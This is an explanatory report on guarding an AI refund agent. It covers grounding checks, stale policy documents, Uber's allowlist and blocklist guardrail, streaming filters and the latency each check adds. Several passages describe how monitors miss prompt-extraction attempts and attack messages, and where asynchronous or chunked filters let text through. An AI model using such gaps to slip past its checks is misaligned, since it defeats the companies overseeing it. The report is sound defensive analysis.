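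The system also compares each claim with the full source, because evidence may be spread across several sections. In the researchers' example, a reply states that verified new users can extend a free trial once by seven days. In the source, one sentence limits the extension to the free trial, another limits eligibility to new users who have verified their identity, and a third gives the length. No single section contains all three, so checking each section separately would reject a true claim. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) also reports that checks on separate sections often fail with real documents. The paper's system reads up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once.

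The check also needs every relevant record. *MuninAI* reports a correction to a list of retrieval tools that had omitted two newer ones. If the refund agent gained a tool for looking up guarantees and nobody updated the guardrail to include it, true statements about guarantees would appear unsupported.

The agent may also find the wrong policy, such as the one for business customers. If the guardrail checks the reply against that same text, the reply will pass. The guardrail should therefore do its own search for the policy, using the order record to determine which rules apply to the customer.

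The comparison usually produces a score, so somebody must choose a threshold. The system in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) keeps a claim if the estimated probability that it is supported is at least 50%, and otherwise deletes or repairs it. A retailer should check exact facts, such as the refund amount, with code instead of a probability.

A good check should look for false denials as well as false promises. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses a scoring guide that counts as false claims both denials of something the customer is owed and invented fees, deadlines or required steps. The guide does not count omissions. If the refund agent recommends store credit and never mentions that the customer can have her money back, every claim in the reply may be true, and a grounding check would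 pass it. The retailer therefore needs a separate rule about what a reply must include.

### How many errors does a grounding check find?

Yu and colleagues tested their system on RAGTruth++, a set of 408 answers and summaries in which human reviewers had marked the unsupported parts. Their results, together with those of two existing detectors, show how widely such checks can differ:

| Check | Miss rate | Precision |
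|---|---|---|
| Full system with GPT-4o mini | 28% | 85% |
| Full system with GLM-4.7 | 2% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini with a single prompt | 37% | 86% |
| Vectara, a commercial detector | 73% | 100% |
| LettuceDetect, a small trained classifier | 77% | 92% |

Splitting replies into claims reduced GPT-4o mini's miss rate from 37% to 28%, while replacing the model reduced it to 2%. Splitting was mainly useful because it let the system locate false passages much more accurately, which helps an employee who has to correct the reply. A retailer that only wants a verdict might do better to spend its money on a stronger model.

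On a larger set of 2,675 answers, GLM-4.7, the better model, missed fewer than 1% of the bad answers, but about a third of its flags were wrong, compared with 22% for GPT-4o mini. Neither figure is a guide to precision at the retailer, where bad replies should be much rarer than in these tests.

The human labels are another source of uncertainty. Annotators originally marked 86 false passages in the 408-answer set, but reviewers who went through it again marked 865. Under the original labels, a check that correctly flagged one of the missing errors would have been counted as making a false block. This may have inflated the false-block rates in studies that used those labels, including one of Sinha's tests. Yu and colleagues relabelled the larger set themselves and used a language model to select which cases to review, so an independent test would be more convincing.

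Customer service also involves conversations, which can be harder to check than single answers. *HalluDetect* (2025) reports an F1 of 69 for a detector tested on 115 chats between legal experts and a consumer-law chatbot, with an average of seven turns each. Negative wording, which is common in returns policies (e.g. "not unless unopened"), may add to the difficulty. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) found that such wording affects error detection in dialogue and other tasks.

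### What if the source is out of date?

Suppose the retailer cut its returns period from 30 days to 14 days yesterday, but the old page is still in the agent's document store. The agent tells a customer they have 30 days, and the reply passes because the guardrail checks it against the same page. A grounding check only compares a reply with a source, so it can't detect an error that is also in the source.

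Old documents can also mislead a model that would otherwise be right. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested models on 50 documented changes of fact and found that outdated documents led them to abandon correct answers they had given without documents. Instructing the models to follow the documents made this worse, and companies often give their agents the same instruction.

A judge told to look for outdated information also needs current information to check against. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) includes a prompt that counts outdated information as an error, but the judge receives only the service policy, the customer's question and the reply. If the policy is outdated, the judge has no newer text to compare it with.

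The better remedy is to control which documents the agent and the guardrail can retrieve. *ContextNest* (2026) allows retrieval only of documents marked "published", not archived versions. This works only if someone updates the status when a policy changes. Reliable dates reduced the errors in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, but always preferring the newest document would create new ones. A customer who bought a kettle last week may still be entitled to the 30 days that applied when she paid, so the guardrail needs the order date as well as the policy date.

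### How does Uber keep an agent within its job?

A reply can be true and still be outside the agent's job, like the poem DPD's chatbot wrote about the company. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber addresses this problem with a language model that checks each customer message before the agent receives it and each reply before the customer sees it.

The system relies on a functional boundary, which separates the requests an agent should handle from those it should reject. If *Q* is the set of all possible requests, the boundary divides it into two sets that do not overlap:

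$$Q = Q_{\text{allow}} \cup Q_{\text{block}}$$

Nobody can list every possible request, so Uber describes categories in ordinary language. An allowlist contains the categories an agent may handle, and a blocklist contains those it must reject. Customer messages and agent replies have separate lists. The refund agent's allowlist might include questions about a refund's progress, while its blocklist might include attempts to extract the agent's instructions.

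A language model drafts the first allowlist from the agent's code, tools, instructions and product requirements. Uber then runs the guardrail in shadow mode, recording its decisions without enforcing them, to find legitimate requests that the draft missed and add them to the list. The blocklist starts with known attacks and can also include harmless off-topic requests. The team tries to remove overlaps between the lists, because a request on both gives the model contradictory instructions.

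Pal and colleagues considered four designs: embeddings, a classifier trained on examples from each agent, a combination of embeddings and a language model, and a language model alone. They rate the designs as low, medium or high but do not publish the measurements behind the ratings. Embeddings were fastest but handled new kinds of request poorly. The trained classifier was less accurate on new agents and when boundaries changed. The combination performed well but required Uber to maintain two systems, so Uber chose the language model alone.

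The choice of model involved a less comfortable trade. Uber wanted each check to take less than 100 milliseconds (ms), and models on outside servers could not meet that limit consistently. It therefore tested models that it could run itself, on requests to one representative agent:

| Model | Legitimate requests approved | Off-topic requests approved | Attacks approved | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
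| Qwen2.5-3B | 49–67% | 5% | 11% | 81 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77–84% | 0.5% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 85–93% | 0% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 99–100% | 5% | 15% | 95 ms |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96–99% | 1% | 7% | 150 ms |

Uber chose Qwen3-30B-A3B, which approved more attacks than any other model in the table. It also approved almost every legitimate request within the time limit, and no other model came close to matching it on both approvals and speed. This seems a sensible choice for an assistant that answers routine questions. A retailer whose assistant can issue large refunds might prefer Qwen3-VL-30B, which took 55 ms longer but approved half as many attacks.

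### Why is the guardrail so fast?

Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only about 3 billion for each token. It writes just one token, which allows or blocks the message. Whether a check should reason before deciding depends partly on how long a customer can wait.

Reading the input therefore takes most of the time. About 93% of the input tokens are instructions and policy text shared by all requests, so Uber's servers store and reuse the results of processing them. In a test on one accelerator (a chip that runs AI models), the median delay was 19 to 25 ms at loads of 5 to 50 requests a second. The P90 latency, the delay that 90% of requests do not exceed, was 57 to 61 ms.

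The slowest 1% of requests took at least 77 ms at the lightest load and at least 104 ms at the heaviest. These figures cover a single call to the model and exclude delays in the network and the rest of the application. Since Uber checks both the customer's message and the agent's reply, each exchange requires two calls.

The system is fast partly because it limits each prompt to 4,096 tokens. In a sample of 23,738 prompts from live traffic, 2.1% exceeded the limit, and the system rejected them without running the model. At the retailer, the same share would be 210 replies a day. The limit could also prevent a guardrail from reading a long conversation. Kang and colleagues found that reading the conversation was essential for judging whether a customer had agreed to a change.

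### Which list works best?

To test the guardrail, Pal and colleagues built PAGE, a set of 2,180 labelled messages. It covers agents for office work, the messaging service Slack, banking and travel. The messages include legitimate requests and replies, attacks, off-topic text, and some that mix acceptable and unacceptable content. Many of the harder off-topic requests would suit another agent, such as a hotel booking sent to the banking agent.

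The main results exclude the 180 mixed messages, which leaves 1,004 acceptable and 996 unacceptable ones. The generic judge received only a short description of the agent, without either list. The last two columns below apply the published error rates to the retailer's 10,000 daily replies, assuming that 1% are bad:

| Instructions to the model | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-block rate | Bad replies missed | Good replies stopped |
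|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic judge | 85.7% | 25.0% | 3.7% | 25 | 366 |
| First allowlist | 93.2% | 9.9% | 3.7% | 10 | 366 |
| Refined allowlist | 95.9% | 4.7% | 3.6% | 5 | 356 |
| Blocklist alone | 71.2% | 49.0% | 8.7% | 49 | 861 |
| Both lists | 94.9% | 2.0% | 8.2% | 2 | 812 |

The allowlist helped mainly with off-topic messages. The generic judge caught 92.6% of attacks but only 57.3% of off-topic messages. The refined allowlist raised these figures to 97.0% and 93.5%. The blocklist alone caught 87.2% of attacks but 14.5% of off-topic messages, because a list of forbidden things can't cover every subject a customer might raise.

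Using both lists gave the lowest miss rate but raised the false-block rate from 3.6% to 8.2%. At the retailer, adding the blocklist would catch three more bad replies a day but also block 456 more good ones. Pal and colleagues reasonably prefer the refined allowlist, although a bank might accept those false blocks if one bad reply could empty an account.

The guardrail also blocked 92.2% of the mixed messages, so a customer who asks for a refund and a dinner recipe in one message would probably get neither. If a company counts those blocks as errors, the refined allowlist's false-block rate rises to 17.1%.

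### How far can a retailer trust these results?

Pal and colleagues refined their allowlist by studying its errors on PAGE and then reported its score on the same messages, which is an obvious problem. They address it in an appendix by splitting PAGE into halves. The first allowlist had a miss rate of 11.0% on one half, and the version refined from its errors there had a miss rate of 4.8% on the other. The false-block rate fell from 4.2% to 3.2%.

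This is good evidence that the improvement did not come from memorising particular messages. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had reported both versions on the same half, but the split is unlikely to explain a difference this large. Evidence for another round of refinement is weaker. With PAGE divided into thirds, the miss rate fell from 5.1% to 2.7%, or only about eight messages, while the false-block rate rose from 2.7% to 3.9%.

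Splitting the data doesn't make it more realistic. Only 234 of PAGE's 2,180 messages were copied or adapted from the human-written tasks in AgentDojo. A language model wrote 972, and templates produced 582 by inserting different names, addresses and sums into fixed wording. Real customers misspell words, change their minds and send incomplete sentences. If similar messages ended up in different parts of the split, the refined list was tested on attacks much like those used to refine it.

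PAGE also says little about false promises. Its category of agent "hallucinations" consists of off-topic text, such as poems, computer code and opinions. The message "you can keep the kettle" would be within the refund agent's job, so a guardrail that checks only whether replies stay within that job would likely let it through. The published scores also combine agent replies with customer messages, which make up more than 60% of the set, so they don't show how well the guardrail checks replies alone.

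The guardrail does not inspect tool calls, so it could pass a polite, relevant reply confirming a refund that went to the wrong customer. Pal and colleagues plan to add checks on tool calls and whole conversations, but PAGE tests neither.

Several recent language models wrote attacks to test the guardrail against determined attackers. Even when the attacker could read the exact allowlist, the guardrail blocked more than 85% of attacks by the strongest model. But the models refused to write between 17% and 71% of the first attacks, so people who write their own might succeed more often.

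There is much less evidence from live use. Pal and colleagues, most of whom work at Uber, report a false-block rate of under 1% in production and a "false-allow" rate of under 2%. They do not say how many messages these rates are based on or how they found the errors. The low false-block rate is consistent with their earlier test, in which the chosen model approved 99% to 100% of legitimate requests. But the production rate probably excludes the 2.1% of prompts rejected for being too long, unless rejecting a prompt does not block the customer's message.

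The false-allow rate is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on the denominator. On PAGE, the researchers divide the number of messages the guardrail missed by the number it should have blocked. If they did the same in production, a rate below 2% would be excellent. If they divided by all traffic, a guardrail that missed all 100 of the retailer's bad replies would still have a false-allow rate of only 1%.

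## How can a reply be checked while it is being written?

Many chat windows stream replies, meaning they display each reply while the model is still writing it. A language model produces one token at a time, and the harness can pass each token on immediately, so the customer starts reading almost at once. At 40 tokens a second, a 160-token reply takes four seconds to finish.

A guardrail that checks whole replies can't start until the model has finished writing. If the harness holds the reply until the check is complete, the customer looks at an empty window for more than four seconds. If it streams the reply and checks it afterwards, the customer may read a false promise before the check begins. Tool calls don't have this problem, because the harness can't run a call until the model has finished writing it.

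Suppose the customer who bought the £400 coffee machine has used it for a week and asks whether she can send it back. The agent writes: "Thanks for getting in touch. We will refund the full £400 if you return the coffee machine within 30 days, even if you have used it. I can email you a returns label today." The retailer takes back unwanted goods only if they are unused. The promise becomes false only at the words "even if you have used it", so what she reads depends on when the check runs.

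### What do Amazon and Microsoft offer?

Amazon Bedrock, a service companies use to run language models, has two modes for checking streamed text. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default synchronous mode collects the reply in chunks and releases each one to the customer only after it passes a scan, which adds some delay.

The asynchronous mode sends each chunk immediately and scans it in the background. The customer may read unacceptable text before the scan finishes, and the guardrail then blocks only the chunks that follow. It also cannot mask sensitive information, for example by replacing a phone number with a placeholder, because the customer might already have the number by the time the scan finds it. A retailer whose agent can read customers' addresses therefore has a good reason to keep the default mode.

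Microsoft offers a similar choice for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service. Microsoft's *Content streaming* explains that, by default, the service holds text in a buffer, checks it and releases it in chunks. A company can instead choose the "Asynchronous Filter", which releases each token immediately and guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter stops the reply after the service has sent nearly 1,000 characters. The coffee-machine reply has only 171 characters, so all of it could be on the screen before the warning arrives.

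Microsoft recommends the default filter for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous filter for internal tools and writing assistants. A shop may not count as a regulated industry, but replies from a refund desk include promises about money, so the default filter seems the better fit.

AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for people who build chat applications, describes streaming from Azure as "slow and in big chunks" and reports that some users fixed this by switching to the asynchronous filter. The switch makes the text flow more smoothly, but it also removes the check before display. A retailer should treat it as a change to its safety controls, even if the developer only wants to improve how the chat window looks.

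Azure's standard filters would miss the coffee-machine promise in either mode, because they look for general harms and protected material such as song lyrics. The retailer needs a check based on its returns policy, and it then has to decide how much unfinished text to check at a time.

### Why is half a reply hard to judge?

A company could take a guardrail that works well on complete replies and run it again each time the reply grows. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, show why this is a bad idea. They trained ordinary classifiers on complete replies, then tested them on both complete and growing ones. They also built the Streaming Content Monitor, a classifier that learns to judge unfinished text. For models with 1.5 billion parameters, the published recall figures imply these error rates:

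| Check | Text it reads | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | Complete reply | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Ordinary classifier | Growing reply | 1.3% | 20.8% |
| Streaming Content Monitor | Growing reply | 2.0% | 2.1% |

At the retailer, the ordinary classifier would wrongly stop about 183 good replies a day if it read them whole, and about 2,060 if it read them while they were being written. Li and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to training, because the classifier has learned to treat any text it reads as finished. Checking each reply repeatedly probably makes the problem worse. If each reading had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, 16 readings would stop about 15% of good replies. Real errors are not independent, since each reading includes the text of the previous one, but each extra reading still adds some chance of a false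 alarm.

To train the monitor, the researchers built FineHarm, a set of 29,000 prompts and replies with a label on every word. Labelling by hand would have been expensive, so a language model marked the harmful sentences, and a simple rule then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. This method is crude, but it gave the monitor examples of where harm begins. On average, the monitor classified a reply after only the first 18% of its tokens.

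The monitor stops a reply after it has flagged *k* tokens as harmful. If *s* is the score of a token and θ is the threshold for flagging it, the rule after *t* tokens is

$$\text{stop if } \sum_{i=1}^{t} \mathbf{1}[s_i \geq \theta] \geq k$$

The bracket counts as 1 when a token's score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. Raising *k* increased precision from about 84% to 98%, but also increased the miss rate from about 1% to 9%. Li and colleagues suggest that customer service might accept more misses to avoid annoying customers with false alarms. This is reasonable if the worst likely output is a rude word, but riskier for refunds, where one word, such as "used", can make a promise false. A check that requires several suspicious words may not trigger until the reply has ended.

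Qwen3Guard-Stream, from the developers of the Qwen language models, also judges each token as it arrives. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) defines three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. A company can run the guard in strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or in loose mode, which lets it through. To find where a reply first becomes unsafe, the guard requires two unsafe verdicts in a row, so a single unsafe verdict does not end a good reply.

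Its harm categories include the disclosure of personal information, which a retailer would find useful, but not false statements about refunds.

### Can a check predict where a reply is going?

A guard that looks for the first unsafe token can act only after something unsafe has appeared. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) presents StreamGuard, a guard that instead uses the text so far to estimate how harmful the finished reply is likely to be. In the paper's example, a reply that begins "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but most ways of finishing it would add them.

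The target is an expected value. Let *x* be the customer's message, *y* the first *t* tokens of the reply, and *z* a possible continuation. A safety judge *H* gives each completed reply a harm score from 0 to 1. The value of the unfinished reply is

$$V(x, y_{\leq t}) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[H(x, y_{\leq t} \,\|\, z)\right]$$

where the two vertical bars mean that the continuation follows the existing text. Nobody can list every continuation, so the researchers draw a sample of *M* of them and take the average score:

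$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(x, y_{\leq t} \,\|\, z^{(m)})$$

In the main version, *M* is 16, with four continuations from each of four language models. This sampling happens before launch, to produce training examples. In live use, StreamGuard makes its estimate directly from the text so far. Each estimate took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds, depending on the guard's size. The faster of two test models took 9.8 milliseconds to write a token, so the guard could keep up on average.

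The same idea could apply to the coffee machine example, with a judge given the returns policy. After "within 30 days," perhaps 4 of 16 continuations would add something false, such as "even if you have used it", while the others would add a correct condition or end the sentence. If the judge scored each false reply 1 and each true one 0, the estimate would be 4/16, or 0.25. After "even if you have", 14 continuations might be false, and the estimate would rise to 0.875. A guard with a threshold of 0.5 would stop the reply there, before the agent wrote "used".

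Kavumba and colleagues tested the guard on 813 unsafe replies and compared it with Qwen3Guard-Stream. The last two rows of the table come from other tests that also contain acceptable replies:

| Result | StreamGuard 8B | Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B-strict |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies stopped on time | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Unsafe replies stopped late | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Unsafe replies missed | 4.9% | 7.9% |
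| False-block rate on difficult harmless replies | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| Average F1 on six tests | 81.9 | 80.4 |

StreamGuard missed about 40 of the 813 replies and Qwen3Guard-Stream missed about 64. The improvement is useful, but a guard only had to act by the end of the first unsafe sentence to count as "on time", because the test's labels identify the sentence and not the exact word. A customer could therefore have read most of an unsafe sentence in a case that counts as a success.

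The two guards' false-block rates are effectively equal, since the 0.1-point gap is smaller than the variation between StreamGuard's training runs. A rate of 4.5% would stop about 446 of the retailer's good replies a day. The real number might be lower, because the test deliberately uses harmless replies that resemble harmful ones.

Guards that read the whole reply still perform better. The best ones in the comparison had an average F1 of 83.6, against 81.9 for StreamGuard. A company with long replies might accept this small gap of 1.7 points so that users see the first word sooner.

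The researchers also trained StreamGuard on the worst of the sampled continuations instead of the average, which made it stop replies earlier but block more good ones. It stopped 95.1% of unsafe replies on time and missed 3.8%, but its false-block rate rose to 6.8%. At the retailer, that increase would stop about 228 more good replies each day.

Forecasting has another disadvantage for a company whose rules often change. StreamGuard was trained on judgments from a version of Qwen3Guard that checks whole replies, so it forecasts what that model would classify as harmful. To forecast violations of its own rules, a retailer would need its own judge and its own sampled replies, and when it changed its returns policy, the old training examples would be wrong.

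### What if the customer sees one sentence at a time?

Checking a reply sentence by sentence is a compromise between checking every token and checking the whole reply, because a complete sentence usually contains enough information to judge. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that checks each sentence in the context of everything before it. While the customer reads the first sentence, the guard checks the second and the model writes the third. A buffer holds each sentence until the guard has approved it.

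This overlap avoids most of the delay from checking. The researchers simulated it with replies that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and a guard that took 36 milliseconds per check. Pausing the model for every check would have added 576 milliseconds. With the buffer, the delay was 36 milliseconds at writing speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, because each check finished before the next chunk was complete. At 320 tokens a second, the guard fell slightly behind and the delay rose to about 103 milliseconds.

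The customer still has to wait for the first chunk to be written and checked. At 40 tokens a second, a 10-token chunk takes a quarter of a second to write, so the first words would appear after about 0.29 seconds, including the check. If an equally fast check ran only on the whole reply, they would appear after about four seconds.

On average across five tests, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly stopped 7.4% of safe ones. Qwen3Guard-Stream's published results on the same tests average 70% and 9.3%. The researchers built one of the five tests, but SentGuard still leads without that test. They did not compare SentGuard with StreamGuard.

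These results are good, but catching a reply in its second sentence is too late if the first was already unacceptable. The false-block rate also varied from 4.5% to 15.2% between tests, so the estimate of 734 good replies wrongly blocked each day at the retailer, which is based on the 7.4% average, could easily be inaccurate.

### What would the customer have read?

The coffee-machine reply makes the schedules easier to compare. Suppose each check knows the returns policy and acts as soon as it has the words it needs:

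| Schedule | Text the customer can read before the check stops the reply |
|---|---|
| Whole reply, checked before release | Nothing |
| Whole reply, checked after release | All three sentences |
| Chunks held until scanned, with a break at the comma | "Thanks for getting in touch. We will refund the full £400 if you return the coffee machine within 30 days," |
| Chunks sent at once | Possibly all three sentences |
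| Token by token | Everything up to "even if you have used" |
| Forecast from likely continuations | Everything up to "even if you have", if the forecast is good |
| Sentence by sentence | "Thanks for getting in touch." |

The held chunks produce the most troublesome result. The customer has used the machine, and she sees a fragment of the reply with a promise of £400 and no mention that using the machine matters. Every word she sees is compatible with the policy, and the check has worked as its designers intended. A synchronous check on chunks can therefore leave a misleading promise on the screen even when it catches the error.

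Releasing whole sentences avoids this if the software divides the text in the right places. SentGuard splits text at punctuation, and its chunks average only about 10 tokens, which is short for a sentence. A retailer should make sure that its own system does not break at commas, which would release the same fragment, or at the full stop in "£39.99".

Sentence checks can also stop an accurate reply. The agent might write, "You can return the machine even if you have used it. This applies only if it is faulty." A guard checking against the policy could reasonably block the first sentence, whereas a whole-reply check would pass both because they are correct together. The retailer could instruct its agent to put conditions first, which is also clearer for customers.

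No test described here measures how well these systems catch false statements about a company. The tests use harmful content, such as instructions for crimes and abusive language, which seems to appear early in a reply. The offending sentence was the first one in 91% of the 813 replies in StreamGuard's timing test. The Streaming Content Monitor stopped about half of harmful replies within the first 10% of their tokens. A false promise may come at the end of an otherwise correct reply, so early detection would probably be less common at a refund desk. The false-block rates may not apply there either, because a guard that reads returns policies has many more possible grounds for stopping a message about coffee machines than a guard trained to detect violence.

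The retailer may not need to check most of its replies while they are being written. The coffee-machine message has 34 words, or perhaps 45 tokens, which a model writing 40 tokens a second finishes in just over a second. If the response-time budget allows that wait, the retailer can hold the whole reply and run its grounding check on all the text at once. Streaming helps more with long replies, such as instructions for descaling the machine, so it is sensible to release those sentence by sentence. Any reply that mentions a refund could still wait for a full check.

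### What does it cost to take text back?

An asynchronous check may delete a message too late, after the customer has read it or taken a screenshot, although the apparent ease of deletion is part of what makes these checks attractive. A model that writes 40 tokens a second produces 1,000 characters in about six seconds, assuming four characters to a token. Someone who reads four words a second can read about 25 words in that time, which is enough to finish the 21-word coffee-machine promise.

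The company's own application has to delete the flagged text. Microsoft's service reports which stretch of text each verdict covers and how much text it has checked so far, but Microsoft advises developers to build the redaction themselves and to use the default mode if their application cannot remove text. A more cautious application could use the same reports to show only text that the filter has already cleared, but this would restore much of the delay that the company chose the asynchronous mode to avoid.

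The customer also needs an explanation, because if a promise of £400 disappears without one, she may reasonably suspect that the shop has changed its mind. The replacement message should give the correct rule, which a filter that only blocks text cannot supply. A tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's reply even though the correct policy was one click away. That case did not involve a deleted message, but it gives a retailer little reason to assume that deleting a promise ends its liability.

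The agent's record of the conversation should contain what the customer saw, with a note that it was wrong and why. If the harness leaves the blocked text in the model's input without the note, the agent may treat the promise as valid and repeat it. If the harness removes the text entirely, the agent won't understand the customer when she writes, "But you just said I could return it." An employee who takes over the conversation needs the same information.

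In both modes, Microsoft also charges for the tokens a model produces before the filter stops it. It warns that its copyright commitment may not cover protected material that the filter flags after it is displayed. Neither drawback is likely to matter much for an agent that handles refunds, but the second could matter for one that recommends books or music.

Some channels offer no way to take text back. The BMW dealer's chatbot sent its offer by text message, which the dealer could not delete from the customer's phone. But text messages and emails arrive whole, so streaming would not let the customer start reading sooner. An agent that uses them can wait for a check on the complete reply before sending it.

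## How much checking fits into an acceptable response time?

A customer waits longer whenever the harness holds a message for a check. The retailer could use that time for one thorough check, several quick ones, or a thorough check of only some replies. The best choice depends on how many bad replies each arrangement stops and how much delay customers will tolerate.

High coverage does not guarantee that a check stops many bad replies. A classifier for harmful content could read every reply, which is 100% coverage, and still pass every false promise. If a check reads a randomly chosen share *c* of replies and has a miss rate of *m*, it stops a share *c*(1 − *m*) of the bad ones. Here are three ways to check the retailer's 10,000 daily replies, 100 of them bad, with invented miss rates:

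| Arrangement | Coverage | Miss rate | Bad replies stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check on every reply | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| Thorough check on a random fifth | 20% | 5% | 19 |
| Thorough check on the riskiest fifth, if it contains 80 of the bad replies | 20% | 5% | 76 |

The last arrangement stops the most bad replies even though it leaves 8,000 unchecked. But it works only if the retailer knows which replies are risky, and a company with a new agent may guess wrong.

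### How long will customers wait for a text reply?

People using a text chatbot may be more patient than developers assume. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of each reply from GPT-4o. The rest of the reply appeared at 25 tokens a second. Some participants did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and others did advice tasks, such as improving an email to a friend.

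The slower replies got slightly better ratings. On a seven-point scale, participants rated thoughtfulness at 5.76 after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds. Usefulness rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9, while the rating at 20 seconds did not differ significantly from either. These effects were small, with delay accounting for about 4% of the variation in thoughtfulness and 3% in usefulness after allowing for the type of task. Delay had no significant effect on trust, frustration or the number of messages people sent.

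Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and only 7% called it frustrating or disruptive. Companies shouldn't expect the same patience from customers seeking refunds, because the researchers paid participants to finish the tasks and nobody was waiting for their own money. The researchers also excluded 63 people whose typical delay exceeded the assigned one by more than 20%, so the results describe steady delays. Real delays vary much more, and a customer who has had four quick answers may think the chat has broken when the fifth takes 20 seconds.

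Evidence from live use is weaker. *Athena* (2020) reports that a conversational bot's user ratings fell for several days after its developers added a component that slowed its replies but did not yet affect their content. Users also began to complain about slow responses, which nobody had done in the previous four weeks. The developers acknowledge that they cannot prove the delay caused the drop, because the ratings were very noisy.

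### Why do phone calls leave less time?

On the phone, a long pause before a reply can suggest a refusal. *The Timing and Construction of Preference* (Kendrick and Torreira, 2015) examined 195 responses in recorded calls and found that after a gap of about 700 milliseconds, responses such as rejections became more common than responses such as acceptances. In *How Long is Too Long?* (Kohtz and Niebuhr, 2017), 28 German listeners judged a person less willing to grant a request as the pause before "yes" grew, particularly beyond 600 milliseconds. A caller who asks for a refund and hears two seconds of silence may therefore expect a refusal.

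People seem to allow a machine more time to respond. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), 54 university participants spoke to nine characters in virtual reality, with response delays of 1.5, 4.0 or 6.5 seconds. One scenario involved returning a shirt to a shop.

After allowing for other factors, delay accounted for 42% of the variation in how quick the characters seemed, 13% in the impression they made, 7% in participants' willingness to talk to them again and 6.5% in their perceived competence. When nothing filled the silence, the last three ratings were significantly worse with a 6.5-second delay than with a 1.5-second delay, but a 4.0-second delay did not make them significantly worse. These effects are larger than those in the text experiment, possibly because each participant experienced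 all three delays and could compare them.

A four-second delay may still be harmful. When the participants chose a favourite character, 31 of the 54 chose one that had answered in 1.5 seconds, and only 12 chose one that had taken four. If speed had made no difference, each delay should have received about 18 choices.

Current voice agents already use much of this time. *τ-Voice* (2026) measured median delays of about 1.4 to 1.7 seconds for agents from Google and OpenAI. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), which simulates customer calls, the system that completed the most tasks had a median delay of 2.64 seconds. If the retailer wanted answers within four seconds, that system would leave about 1.4 seconds to check a typical reply, and less for a slow one.

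### How do the delays add up?

Checks that run one after another add their delays. Checks that run in parallel take as long as the slowest:

$$T_{\text{series}} = \sum_i t_i \qquad\qquad T_{\text{parallel}} = \max_i t_i$$

Suppose a privacy check takes 50 ms, a check on the agent's permitted topics takes 100 ms, and a grounding check takes 800 ms. Together they take 950 ms in series and 800 ms in parallel. When they run in parallel, a faster privacy check saves the customer no time, because the response still has to wait for the grounding check.

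Running checks in series can save money, because a cheap check can stop a reply before the retailer pays for an expensive one. Response times with parallel checks also become less predictable as more checks are added, because the harness has to wait for the slowest one. If each of five checks independently overran its usual time on 5% of replies, at least one would overrun on about 23% of them.

Each synchronous check delays the agent's response. The cracked-kettle request involves an order look-up, a refund and a reply, so an 800 ms check at each step would add 2.4 seconds. A request with eight tool calls and a reply would take 7.2 seconds longer. Kang and colleagues' PolicyGuard avoids some of this delay because it runs only before calls that change a record. At the refund desk, the same rule would exempt the look-up and reduce the delay from 2.4 to 1.6 seconds.

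Checks add to the agent's own response time, which varies a lot. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) measured delays in a chat tool for researchers. With streaming on, the median wait for the first characters was 0.55 to 2.04 seconds, depending on the set-up. The P95 latency, which 95% of requests do not exceed, ranged from 0.67 to 20.3 seconds. With streaming off, which is closer to a service that holds each reply for a check, the P95 ranged from 3.5 to 17 seconds. A retailer that budgets from the median alone may overlook that some customers could wait 17 seconds before its guardrail starts.

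### What does a cascade save?

A cascade uses a quick check to decide which replies need a slow one. Suppose a 20 ms check reads every reply and sends 10% to an 800 ms check. The average delay is then

$$20 + 0.1 \times 800 = 100 \text{ ms}$$

The mean latency is 100 ms, but nine replies in ten take 20 ms and the tenth takes 820 ms, so the P95 latency is 820 ms. The P90 latency is only 20 ms, because exactly 90% of replies finish by then. A company that monitored only the mean and the P90 would therefore not notice the slow replies, and the retailer would have 1,000 of them a day. If a conversation has six replies and each has an independent 10% chance of going to the slow check, 47% of customers will experience the longer delay at least once.

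The cascade also changes how many bad and good replies are blocked. Suppose the quick check forwards 95 of the 100 bad replies and 905 good ones to the slow check, which has the error rates from the retailer's first example (a 10% miss rate and a 3.6% false-block rate). The slow check then blocks about 86 bad replies and 33 good ones, compared with 90 and 356 when it reads every reply.

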